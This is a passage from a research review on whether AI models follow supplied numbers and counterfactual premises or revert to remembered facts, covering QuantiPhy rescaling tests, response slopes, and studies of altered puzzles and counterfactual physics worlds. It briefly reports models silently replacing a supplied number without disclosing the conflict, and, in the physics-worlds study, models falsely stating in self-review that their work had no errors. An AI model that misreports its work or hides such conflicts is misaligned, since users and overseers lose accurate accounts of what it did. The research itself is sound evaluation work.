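The counterfactual-prior test makes the supplied number false but leaves the video and question unchanged. Li and colleagues ran it on the 161 two-dimensional questions from their blind test, multiplying each supplied number by a factor α. The ten factors were 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 5, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 700. The correct answer is also multiplied by α, so they could grade the replies without measuring the videos again. With a factor of 5, for example, the yellow car becomes 28.35 m long and its correct width becomes 12.15 m.

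### Why the answer should scale

Write ρ for the supplied number, p for the same quantity in pixels, and q for the target in pixels. The scale factor γ is ρ/p, so the answer to a two-dimensional question is

y = γ × q = (ρ/p) × q = ρ × (q/p)

The ratio q/p depends only on the video. The video stays the same, so multiplying ρ by α multiplies y by α.

One question on the project website of Li and colleagues gives the diameter of some billiard balls as 57.4 mm and asks how fast the orange ball is moving at the one-second mark. If the ball is 41 pixels across and covers 270 pixels a second, the scale γ is 57.4/41, or 1.4 mm per pixel, and the speed is 378 mm/s, or 37.8 cm/s. Multiplying the diameter by 20, to 1.148 m, makes the ball unrealistically large but the calculation no harder. The scale becomes 28 mm per pixel and the speed 756 cm/s.

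The same proportion holds whether the supplied number is a size, a speed or an acceleration. An answer that was a duration or a ratio of two lengths would not change, but QuantiPhy has no questions with such answers.

Proportionality can fail when the question also gives a second length, as the three-dimensional questions do by stating distances from the camera. If the stated width of a ball is multiplied by ten but its distance is unchanged, the ball should look ten times as wide through the same lens, which contradicts the video. Tan and colleagues treat such a prompt as having no correct answer. In their version of the test, they multiply every supplied size, speed, acceleration and distance by the same α, which describes a larger world that would look identical on film. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by using only two-dimensional questions.

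Gravity can act as a second fixed quantity even when the question doesn't mention it. A ball in free flight accelerates at about 9.8 m/s², so its fall shows how many metres a pixel covers. *SceneRuler* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a system that rebuilds a small three-dimensional model of each scene and measures the answer there. In 31 of 158 QuantiPhy questions, gravity helped to fix the system's scale alongside the supplied number. If a tester multiplies the supplied number by ten in such a question, the new scale makes the ball appear to accelerate at 98 m/s². QuantiPhy requires models to reason from the supplied conditions alone, so the correct answer still follows from the new number. But a model that doesn't follow the new number has a physical reason, and not just a habit of giving typical sizes.

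### How far the scores fell

The table shows mean relative accuracy on the 161 questions, first with the true number and then averaged over the ten false ones.

| | True number | Rescaled number | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 15.4 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 29.9 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.8 | 14.4 | 71% |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 31.6 | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 34.2 | 29.6 | 13% |
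| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.4 | 11.6 | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1 | 34.0 | 32% |

Li and colleagues write that most models' scores drop by 80%, and that even the strongest model's score drops by 70%. The 70% figure fits ChatGPT-5.1, the leader on the full benchmark, but none of the 21 models drops by 80%. The largest drop is 77%, for Phi-4-Multimodal, and the median is 51%.

They also write that the answers stay close to the magnitudes of ordinary experience. To see what that would look like, take a model that answered every original question exactly right and then gave the same answer y whatever the supplied number. Its relative error on an altered question would be

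|y − αy| / αy = |1/α − 1|

For α = 0.2 the error is 4, and for smaller factors it is larger. For α = 50 and above it is at least 0.98. These errors all exceed the widest tolerance in the scoring rule, 0.9, so they score 0. The only other factor, α = 5, gives an error of 0.8, which falls within one of the ten tolerances and scores 0.1. The average score over the ten factors is therefore 0.01, or 1%.

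A fixed answer, one that doesn't change with the supplied number, would score little higher if it was wrong to begin with. If it was double the truth it would average 3%, and it would have to be nearly fifty times the truth to reach 15%. The lowest score among the 21 models is 8.4%, from a model that scored only 11.1% with the true numbers. So the models did respond at least partly to the supplied number, and describing them as simply anchored to familiar magnitudes is too strong.

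It is harder to tell from these scores how the models responded. ChatGPT-5.1 might have followed the number fully in about a quarter of the questions and ignored it in the rest, since a quarter of 56.1 is roughly 14. Or it might have followed the number partway in every question. Suppose a model starts with exactly the right answer and raises it fivefold whenever the supplied number rises tenfold. At α = 100 its answer would grow 25-fold, a quarter of the correct increase. Over the ten factors it would average 18%, slightly more than ChatGPT-5.1 did, even though it uses the number considerably every time. Because most of the factors are extreme, a model that responds modestly too little loses nearly as many points as one that doesn't respond at all.

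### The response slope

Tan and colleagues measure the response directly. They ask each question at several values of α, take the logarithm of each answer and of each α, and fit a straight line by least squares. The slope of the line is the response slope s. If a model's answers follow the rule

ŷ(α) = c × α^s

then log ŷ = log c + s × log α, and the slope recovers s, which is 1 for full use of the supplied number and 0 for none. A mistake in measuring the video alters c, which moves the whole line up or down without tilting it, provided the model makes the same mistake each time. Nobody needs to know the correct answer to compute the slope.

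The billiard question can be worked by hand. Suppose a tester asks it with α at 0.1, 1 and 10, so that the correct answers are 3.78, 37.8 and 378 cm/s, and a model replies 8, 38 and 190. The base-10 logarithms of the replies are 0.90, 1.58 and 2.28, and those of α are −1, 0 and 1. With three evenly spaced points, the least-squares slope is half the difference between the last value and the first:

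s = (2.28 − 0.90) / 2 = 0.69

An ordinary benchmark would ask only the middle question and give the model full marks.

Tan and colleagues show a real question on which the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B did much worse. Given the true number, it answered 38.4 cm/s. When they multiplied the number by 20, its answer fell by 2%, when it should have risen to 768 cm/s. The slope between those two points is about −0.01.

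The main test used seven factors from 0.01 to 100 on the 159 validation questions. The table gives the median slope for each of the eight models, the share of questions with a slope below 0.5, and the median slope for some kinds of video and question.

| | All questions | Slope below 0.5 | Internet footage | Background removed | Size from speed | Size from acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
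| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 16% | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.90 | 29% | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86 | 30% | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.83 | 33% | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.71 | 38% | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.71 | 38% | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.71 | 35% | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
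| GLM-4.6V | 0.69 | 39% | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Four of the eight models have a median slope of about 0.7. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, a tenfold change in the supplied number typically changes their answers about fivefold, as with the imaginary model above. But the slopes vary widely between questions. GPT-5.1 has a slope below 0.5 on 38% of the questions, so its behaviour is somewhere between following the number partway every time and following it fully some of the time.

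Pooled over the eight models, the median slope was 0.42 on internet footage and 0.93 on clips with the background removed. Tan and colleagues think that models rely more on remembered magnitudes when the objects are easy to recognise. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the background. The 29 internet questions and the 18 background-removed ones concern different scenes, and the background-removed clips are all computer-rendered. The slope is also high on rendered clips that keep their backgrounds (0.82) and on real footage shot in a laboratory (0.89), so neither real footage nor a visible background is enough to produce the low slope on internet footage.

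Answers also changed too little when a question supplied a speed or an acceleration and asked for a size. The pooled slope on these questions was 0.42, compared with 0.90 or more for every other pairing of motion and size. Accelerations accounted for most of this weakness, with a slope of 0.09, compared with 0.64 for speeds. For example, if a question supplies gravity as 9.8 m/s² and asks for the height of someone who is 1.7 m tall, changing the supplied value to 98 m/s² makes the correct answer 17 m. A model with a slope of 0.09 would raise its answer from 1.7 m to only about 2.1 m.

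There are at least two possible explanations for this. The model may fail to set aside two familiar facts at once, the strength of gravity and the height of people. Or it may be unable to measure the acceleration, which requires positions in three frames and greatly amplifies small errors in them. In that case it would probably have to guess the height. Either explanation would produce a slope near zero.

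Tan and colleagues also measured the effect of rescaling the camera distances along with the other numbers. On 90 questions that supply such distances, Qwen3-VL-8B had a median slope of 0.76 when they rescaled everything together and 0.14 when they changed only the main number. Changing only the main number made the prompt contradict itself, which caused most of the apparent failure.

Their results and those of Li and colleagues do not agree on every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 71% of its score in the first test but has the highest slope in the second. Tan and colleagues told their models to trust the supplied values, which may account for much of the difference, but the two groups also used different questions and factors. Settling the matter would require a test with and without that instruction.

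A slope close to 1 does not show that a model used the video. ChatGPT-5.1 answered 2,268 m for the 5,670 m car, apparently from a remembered ratio, yet the slope between its earlier answer of 2.44 m and this one is 0.99.

The most recent QuantiPhy scores are much higher, but they come from questions with the true numbers, without rescaling. In November 2026, He and colleagues measured 62.4 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 70.9 for their own system on 158 of the validation questions. Their system's reconstruction should follow a changed number closely, because it takes its scale from that number. However, GPT-6.1 Sol receives the reconstruction, decides whether to use it, and gives the final answer. It gave its own number in 76 of the 147 cases where the reconstruction offered a value, and it might do so more often if the supplied number looked wrong.

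### Where the number gets lost

A slope below 1 doesn't by itself show that world knowledge overrode the supplied number. Tan and colleagues narrowed down the cause with several more tests, each on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL-8B or both.

The researchers simulated simple scenes, such as a block sliding to rest, and asked the two models by what factor an outcome would change if one property changed. These questions stated every property and needed no units. The models matched the known law on 86% and 84% of the questions where the outcome changes, and on all 87 where it does not, so ignorance of physics is not their main problem. The researchers then asked for outcomes in metres, which the models had to measure from the video. A heavier block of the same material stops after the same distance, so changing its mass should not change the answer. On questions like this, the models' answers changed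 by more than 10% in 95% and 77% of cases, typically by about a factor of two.

Part of the problem is how models handle units. Tan and colleagues rewrote the supplied length in millimetres or kilometres without changing its value, so that 1 cm became 10 mm. The answer should have stayed the same, but it did so only 13 to 30% of the time, and 40 to 58% of the answers changed by more than a factor of two. Some of this may be ordinary variation, because hosted models can answer the same prompt differently each time. Implausibility should not explain the changes, since 10 mm is exactly as believable as 1 cm. Unit errors like these can make answers erratic when the supplied number is rescaled, even if the model does not tend to replace that number with a typical one.

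Another of their tests does point to remembered sizes. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B for the ratio of the answer to the supplied number, which the video alone determines. If the model measured this ratio, it would stay the same when the supplied number changed. If the model first settled on an answer in metres and then divided, the ratio would fall to a tenth when the supplied number rose tenfold. With a tenfold increase, the ratio fell to about an eighth. But when they cut the supplied number to a tenth, the ratio rose by a factor of only 1.3, where a fixed answer in metres would have made it rise tenfold. The model seems to have mostly ignored the larger number and mostly used the smaller one.

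Another test rescales the image and keeps the text the same. Meivar and colleagues cut objects out of photographs, placed them on a plain grey background, and enlarged them by a factor of 1.4 or shrank them by a factor of 0.6. If a model judged size by how much of the image an object fills, the ratio of its answers for the enlarged and shrunken versions would be 1.4/0.6, or about 2.33. If it ignored the zoom, the ratio would be 1, which is sensible because zooming in doesn't change an object's real size. The answers of the 12 models tested shifted, but in no consistent direction. A test that recorded only whether the answers changed would count these shifts as use of the image.

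### Doubting a car 5,670 metres long

The counterfactual-prior test treats any departure from α times the original answer as an error. But a person who read that a car was 5,670 m long would suspect a mistake and probably guess that the unit should be millimetres, because the car is actually 5,670 mm long. Some of the ten factors in the main test could prompt the same kind of correction. Multiplying by 100, for example, gives a car of 567 m, which looks like centimetres labelled as metres. A model that silently corrected the unit and measured the video perfectly would answer 2.43 m and score zero.

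In other settings, researchers count this kind of resistance as a success. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked models questions and gave them documents in which the answer had been changed. For drug doses, sports records and news, they multiplied the number by factors from 0.1 to 10. They counted an error when a model had answered correctly without the document but adopted the false value after seeing it. GPT-4o made this error 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Models adopted a false value less often the further it was from the truth.

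In one example, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer both when it accepted a supplied number and when it rejected one. The correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for a certain use was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when asked without a document. It accepted an altered document that gave 45 mg. It rightly rejected one that gave 300 mg, but went back to its incorrect answer of 20 mg.

Whether a model should reject a supplied number therefore depends on the task. A question about drug doses calls for the true answer, while a QuantiPhy question calls for the answer that follows from the supplied number. Relying on the supplied number makes sense because the benchmark includes simulated scenes, from blood cells to galaxies, where everyday sizes are no guide. A toy car filmed close up can also look like a real one, and the supplied length may be the only sign that it is a toy. A model that replaces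 the toy's 10 cm with 4.5 m because cars are usually that long will get every other measurement in the scene wrong.

The suspicion of a typing error also cannot explain all of the results. Tan and colleagues told their models in advance to accept unusual values, and found partial responses all the same. Scores fell at mild factors too. With the true numbers, GPT-5.1 scored 42.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50.2. At α = 0.3, which turns a billiard ball into a marble 17 mm across, they scored 26.9 and 23.4. At α = 3 they scored 33.9 and 39.5. (The scoring rule explains part of the gap between the two factors. A correct original answer, repeated unchanged, earns 0.3 at α = 3 and nothing at α = 0.3.)

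Explicit instructions also have a limited effect in text-only tasks. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established what each of six models believed on a set of questions. They then supplied passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. The models were told to answer only from the passage, but all six did worse when it contradicted their beliefs. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower with the absurd passages than with the agreeing ones.

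They also gave the opposite instruction, to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2 then scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 71.8% with absurd ones and 33.7% with plausible ones. The model was therefore influenced by plausible text even when told to ignore it, and was not persuaded by absurd text even when told to accept it. The conflict made little difference only when the task was to copy out a sentence.

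#### Saying so, or silently replacing it

A model that doubts a number can use it or replace it, with or without telling the user. A helpful reply about the long car would say that 5,670 m is probably a slip for 5,670 mm, and would give the width as 2,436 m for the stated length and 2.44 m for the corrected one. A reply of only "2.4 m" is the most likely to mislead. A user who had made a slip would get the right width by luck and never learn of the error, while one who meant the number would get an answer to a different question.

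QuantiPhy cannot distinguish between these replies because its prompt asks for only a number and a unit, so a model that follows the prompt cannot mention a doubt. A low score in the counterfactual-prior test therefore shows that the answer did not follow the supplied number. It is not evidence that the model would have hidden its disagreement from a user who allowed comments.

Models often don't mention that a supplied document conflicts with the answer they would otherwise give, even when they have room to do so. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models multiple-choice questions that all five could answer correctly, together with a document supporting a wrong option. The models had to write a short justification before choosing. Only about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned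 it considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification that a user would see, while Claude mentioned it more often in the justification.

In that study, models most often failed by adopting the document's claim without comment, whereas QuantiPhy focuses on models that disregard the supplied number. In both cases, the user cannot tell that there was a conflict or how the model resolved it. Luo and colleagues also found that models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep their original answer. If that carries over to physical measurements, a model that starts to express doubts about supplied numbers may also follow them less.

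#### Two controls

With mild factors, the changed number doesn't look like an obvious typing error that a model would be right to ignore. With α at 0.8 and 1.25, the yellow car would be 4.54 m or 7.09 m long, and few readers would object to either. Mean relative accuracy can't show whether the model used the changed number at these factors, because a correct original answer that ignored the change would still score 0.7 in both cases. The response slope can, but only with a lot of data. Suppose a model's answers vary by about 25% between runs, or 0.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. A slope fitted to one question at those two factors would have a standard error of about 0.7, which is too large to be useful. Averaging over 159 questions would reduce it to about 0.06. Extreme values need less data, and the seven wide factors that Tan and colleagues used would give a standard error of about 0.03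 on a single question.

The other control is to state that the number is hypothetical: "Suppose this car were 5,670 m long, and everything else in the scene were larger in the same proportion. How wide would it be?" This wording rules out the interpretation that the number is a typing error. It also accounts for gravity, since falling objects in the enlarged scene would accelerate faster in metres per second squared.

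The two controls are most informative together. A tester can ask each question with mild and extreme factors, each with and without the word "suppose". If the slope is low only for extreme factors in the plain wording, the model probably discounted the number as implausible, and the tester still has to check whether its stated reasoning mentioned this. If the slope is low in all four conditions, implausibility is a poor explanation, and the model either neglects the number or cannot do the conversion. The results of Sun and colleagues suggest that many models will fall in between, responding more to the number under the explicit wording but still responding less as the number becomes less plausible.

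## Changing the premises of problems stated in words

A word problem can test whether a model follows what it is told without requiring it to see anything. A tester can turn the question about the yellow car into a word problem by writing, "A car is 5.67 m long. On a scale drawing its length is 135 mm and its width 58 mm. How wide is the car?" The calculation is still 58/135 × 5.67 m, but every measurement is in the text, so poor vision cannot explain an answer of 1.8 m.

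A wrong answer still has several possible causes. The model may have misread the premise, or read it correctly and made a calculation error. It may also have overridden the premise, meaning that it registered what the problem stated but reasoned as if the familiar version were true. Researchers have had mixed success in distinguishing these causes.

### Editing one number

Suppose a well-known problem has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and the answer 96. A tester changes 12 to 15, which makes the answer 120. A model that still replies 96 has probably recalled the old answer, since an arithmetic mistake would be unlikely to produce exactly 96.

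In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this edit NumEdit. They applied it to MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school maths problems in 11 languages, and tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They kept only the problems that a model had solved within ten attempts without writing any reasoning, because it might have memorised those.

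In English, the models gave the old answer to 27% to 32% of the edited problems when they had to answer at once, and to 16% to 25% when they could reason first. These figures overstate recall, because about a tenth of the edited problems still had the same answer. The 32-billion-parameter model, for example, gave the old answer to 20% of the problems after reasoning. If it solved every problem whose answer had not changed, it gave an outdated answer to only about 11% of the rest. The models also attempted each problem ten times, and a single match with the old answer was presumably enough to count.

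As a control, Liu and colleagues reworded the problems without changing the numbers. After reasoning, the models solved at least 99% of the reworded English problems, so they were not relying on the exact wording. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recompute the answer, and the results support this, at least for easy problems. But a model could give an outdated answer either because it overlooked the new number or because it overrode it, and NumEdit does not distinguish between the two.

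A fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of recall than an answer that fits the original premises. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with plausible invented ones. They asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same 12 questions about each original and its invented versions. All nine did significantly worse on the invented versions when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. The largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 points.

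But when the models failed on an invented document, they rarely gave the answer that was correct for the original. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points both on the reasoning questions and on questions that only required finding a fact in the text, which suggests that unfamiliar material made even reading harder.

### Altering a familiar problem

A tester can also change a condition so that the usual method no longer applies. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this with a puzzle about breeding rabbits, whose numbers normally grow as the Fibonacci sequence. In the changed version the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number stays the same. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and produced the Fibonacci sequence. Another problem included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about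 moving discs between pegs. The model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

Their full set has 164 items. Of these, 84 are altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from a benchmark called MATH500. The other 80 are variations on ten classic puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five pairs of models, each with and without extended reasoning. (DeepSeek V3 and R1 are separate models, while each of the others is one model in two modes.)

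| | Altered AIME, without reasoning | Altered AIME, with reasoning | Altered puzzles, without reasoning | Altered puzzles, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4 | 29.6 | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7 | 20.8 | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 45.6 | 39.7 | 54.0 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 | 46.1 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 52.8 |

Extended reasoning greatly reduced the Qwen models' scores but did not change Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the puzzles. The smaller gaps in the AIME columns may be noise, because only 34 AIME problems were altered.

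To separate overriding from misreading, Jang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the altered condition, then computed accuracy only for responses that passed. On the altered AIME problems, 76.8% of responses from Qwen3-32B with reasoning enabled passed, and 33.3% of those were correct. So in roughly half of all attempts, the response reflected the altered condition in its opening paragraphs but still gave a wrong answer.

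This check works less well for models whose reasoning is hidden. On the puzzles, only 39.8% of the responses from OpenAI's o4-mini passed, probably because OpenAI does not release the model's full reasoning, so the judge had little to read.

A model that registers the condition and still answers wrongly might also have failed because the new calculation was too hard. Qwen3-32B solved 72.8% of the original AIME problems, but the altered ones may have been harder. Jang and colleagues therefore compared each paragraph of a response with a solution to the original problem and a solution to the altered one. Accuracy fell sharply only once more than about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution. This is better evidence that the models went wrong by following the old method, although a paragraph that considers the old method in order to reject it would also count as close to the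 original solution.

Jang and colleagues also told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it had to follow the instructions. Three versions of this hint raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, still far below its score on the originals. Suspecting a typo therefore explains at most some of the failures. Cutting the reasoning off after 2,000 tokens (word fragments) raised the score more, to 51.5%, but lowered the score on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%.

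### Stipulating a different rule

An earlier design changes a convention that the whole task depends on. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on 11 tasks changed in this way, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero.

The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in other bases. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In 45 + 27, the right column is 5 + 7, which makes one nine with three left over, so the last digit is 3 and 1 carries. The left column is then 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 73, compared with 72 in base 10.

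A model that answers 72 may not have understood what "base 9" means. Wu, Qiu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the changed rule. For arithmetic, they asked which whole number comes after a given one. In base 9, 18 is followed by 20, while 17 is followed by 18 as usual. A model that carries in the first case but not the second understands the rule at least superficially. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when it reasoned step by step and its score on the check.

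| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Addition after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 failed 61% of the base-9 additions but only 10% of the check questions, so misunderstanding the rule explains few of its errors. Claude 1.3 got 0.9% of the additions right, but it also failed more than half of the check questions, so it may have failed the additions only because it didn't understand the rule.

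A model can pass the check and still have trouble with the computation. Wu, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not match the difficulty exactly, because base 11 has an extra digit and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. But difficulty does not explain very well why GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rare. Practice in training seems to have mattered more than closeness to base 10. The worked examples closed most of the gap, so GPT-4 could carry out the procedure when shown how. Counting the wrong answers that equalled the base-10 sum would show more directly how often it had slipped back into ordinary arithmetic.

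#### Changing the laws of physics

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) ran a related test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one invented world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, and a third, Decay World, has altered laws in four areas of physics. The models were given 10 to 12 observations in everyday language instead of the laws themselves. From these they had to infer the rules, write them in usable form, and predict what would happen in new situations. In a final stage they reviewed their own work.

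The models passed 6 of 15 runs in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's, and none of 15 in Decay World. A model might have failed a run because it never found the law, rather than because it understood the law and overrode it. The kind of error is more informative than the number of passes. In Decay World, the models almost never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but they often got its size wrong by reverting to standard physics.

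For example, a steady push in the F = mv world produces a steady speed, so pushing an object for twice as long moves it twice as far. Under Newton's laws, an object that starts from rest and meets no friction goes four times as far. A model that answered "four times" for the F = mv world would correctly predict that a longer push moves the object farther, but it would get the ratio wrong.

In at least two thirds of the runs that contained an earlier error, the model reported in its final review that there was none.

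Other tests keep the laws the same and vary something that should make no difference. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a problem about an object moving in a circle, where the required force is 18 N and the temperature of the track wall is irrelevant. When the temperature was given as 18 °C, matching the number in the correct answer, the probability a Qwen model assigned to that answer fell by a factor of about ten (2.30 nats). The model answered 6 N at every temperature, so a tester who looked only at its answers would have seen no effect. The paper also includes problems that restate a unit without redefining it, such as by giving 200 W as 0.2 kW or 200 J/s.

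#### Changing a fact

When a premise changes one fact, a model must set that fact aside and keep using the rest of what it knows. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to drop the fact that Paris is in France but remember that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. If the premise moved New York to Canada instead, the Eiffel Tower would still be in France, so a model cannot succeed by always repeating the country in the premise.

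GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) answered yes-or-no questions about causes, on which guessing would score 50%. When the premise agreed with what the models had learned in training, accuracy was 90% or higher. When it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy fell to between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted what they had learned, such as that heavy rain causes deserts to expand, accuracy fell to about 50%. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its accuracy to about 90% on premises that added new information but helped little on those that contradicted its training.

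A score near 50% is hard to interpret. If the premise reverses the correct answer, a model that always relied on its own knowledge would score close to zero. Yamin and colleagues describe the answers as alternating between the model's stored fact and the one stated in the premise. That is consistent with the score, but so is guessing.

*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) controlled for difficulty more tightly. Its benchmark, CounterLogic, uses problems of the same logical form with either believable or unbelievable conclusions. For example, deducing that all pigs can fly from the premises that all pigs are birds and all birds can fly is no harder than the same deduction about sparrows. Across CounterLogic and five other datasets, 11 models averaged 72% accuracy when the content agreed with knowledge from their training and 58% when it conflicted, although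 they were instructed to reason only from the premises.

Negation widened the gap to more than 30 points on two forms of argument, but adding steps did not widen it. So the models were more likely to make mistakes when they had to negate a statement that conflicted with their prior knowledge.

Joishy and colleagues halved the average gap, to 7 points, by asking the model whether the conclusion was believable before asking whether it followed. This may have stopped the model from answering one question in place of the other, though the extra step also gave it more room to reason. In the study by Luo and colleagues, however, models were more likely to keep the original answer when they noticed a conflict, but only Joishy and colleagues told their models to set their own knowledge aside.

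### Long "what if" questions

Many questions about hypothetical worlds have no single right answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 such questions, including "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?", and asked six models for long explanations. They cite work by Yamin and by Joishy and Balappanawar as evidence that models often return to real-world assumptions, and they look for the same failure in these longer answers.

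GPT-5.4 gave every response two scores and averaged them. For the first, it broke the response into causal claims and checked whether the text supported each link. For the second, it graded the response against a list of requirements written for that question, including whether the response stuck to the premise. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1, and GLM-5.1 scored lowest with 52.0. GPT-5.4's scores correlated well with those of human graders (0.83, compared with 0.94 between humans).

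These totals combine many faults, so Wang and colleagues labelled the faults in every response that scored below 60. For five of the models, 30% to 39% of these weak responses departed from the premise, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.5. Missing causal links were more common for every model, at 49% to 70%. So models do drift back to the real world in long answers, but more often they stay within the premise and fail to explain how one thing leads to another. The percentages don't measure how often the stronger responses drifted.

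### When a memorised fact competes with a stated one

Early experiments on small models give mixed evidence on whether a model finds it harder to set aside a fact that it knows better.

*Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) gave five models sentences such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with", and compared the probabilities of "cabbages" and "fish" as the next word. GPT-3, the strongest of the five, gave a higher probability to the word that fitted the premise in 71.3% of a large set of such items. It also had the strongest knowledge of the real facts. When the text stated the real fact instead, such as that cats are carnivores, it favoured the counterfactual word ("cabbages" in this example) only 2.5% of the time. All five models followed the premise more strongly on items where their knowledge of the real fact was stronger.

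Much of this may have been word association, since "vegetarians" makes "cabbages" more likely whatever the rest of the sentence means. To check, Li, Yu and Ettinger kept the premise but began the next sentence with "In reality", so that "fish" became correct. GPT-3's preference for "cabbages" and similar words fell from 71.3% to 28.0%, but GPT-2's fell only from 53.7% to 51.9%. The researchers suggest that facts that are common in training data may also appear there in more hypothetical sentences, so a model may not need to reason about the premise.

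Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, found the opposite tendency in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of small models whose training text is public. They wrote prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" for nearly 63,000 pairs of country and city. The models were more likely to answer with the memorised capital when the country appeared often in the training text, and larger models (up to 2.8 billion parameters) did so more than smaller ones. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, they traced much of the competition between the two answers to a single attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones. This head pushed the output towards the memorised capital. When they reversed and weakened its contribution, the model gave the city in the prompt 88% of the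 time and the memorised capital 4%. Making the model favour the memorised capital was harder, and the method did not always work on other tasks.

The two studies may disagree because their prompts differ. "If cats were vegetarians" is clearly hypothetical, and a model that has learned a lot about cats can work out what would follow. "The capital of Poland is London" is a false statement, and the prompt doesn't indicate whether the question is about the real Poland or the one described. A model that answers "Warsaw" may be correcting an error, as a person might.

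## Showing a video that contradicts expectation

A video can contradict expectation even when the prompt contains no false statement. For example, a video might show a ball that rolls towards a row of dominoes but passes beside them and leaves them standing, and the prompt might ask, "Did the ball hit the dominoes?" A tester can ask the same question about a video in which the ball does hit them, so the answer can only be found in the video.

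Li and colleagues describe a video in which a simulated basketball moves on what looks like an ordinary indoor court but accelerates at only about 1 m/s², roughly a tenth of normal gravity. The question gave the ball's diameter and asked for its acceleration at 0.5 seconds and its speed at 1.5 seconds. ChatGPT-5.1 answered 9.8 m/s² and 9.8 × 1.5 = 14.7 m/s, and both answers scored zero. Its displayed reasoning contained no pixel measurement or scale factor.

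The model seems to have got 14.7 m/s by multiplying the textbook value of gravity by the 1.5 seconds in the question, taking nothing from the video. Treating the clip as slow motion would have given a different answer. Slowing a video by a factor k divides every apparent acceleration by k², so a real falling ball slowed about 3.1 times would appear to accelerate at 1 m/s². The 1.5 seconds of video would then cover only 0.48 seconds of real time, and a ball dropped from rest would be moving at 4.7 m/s. Like the yellow-car traces, this example is hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often models do this.

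### Scoring in pairs

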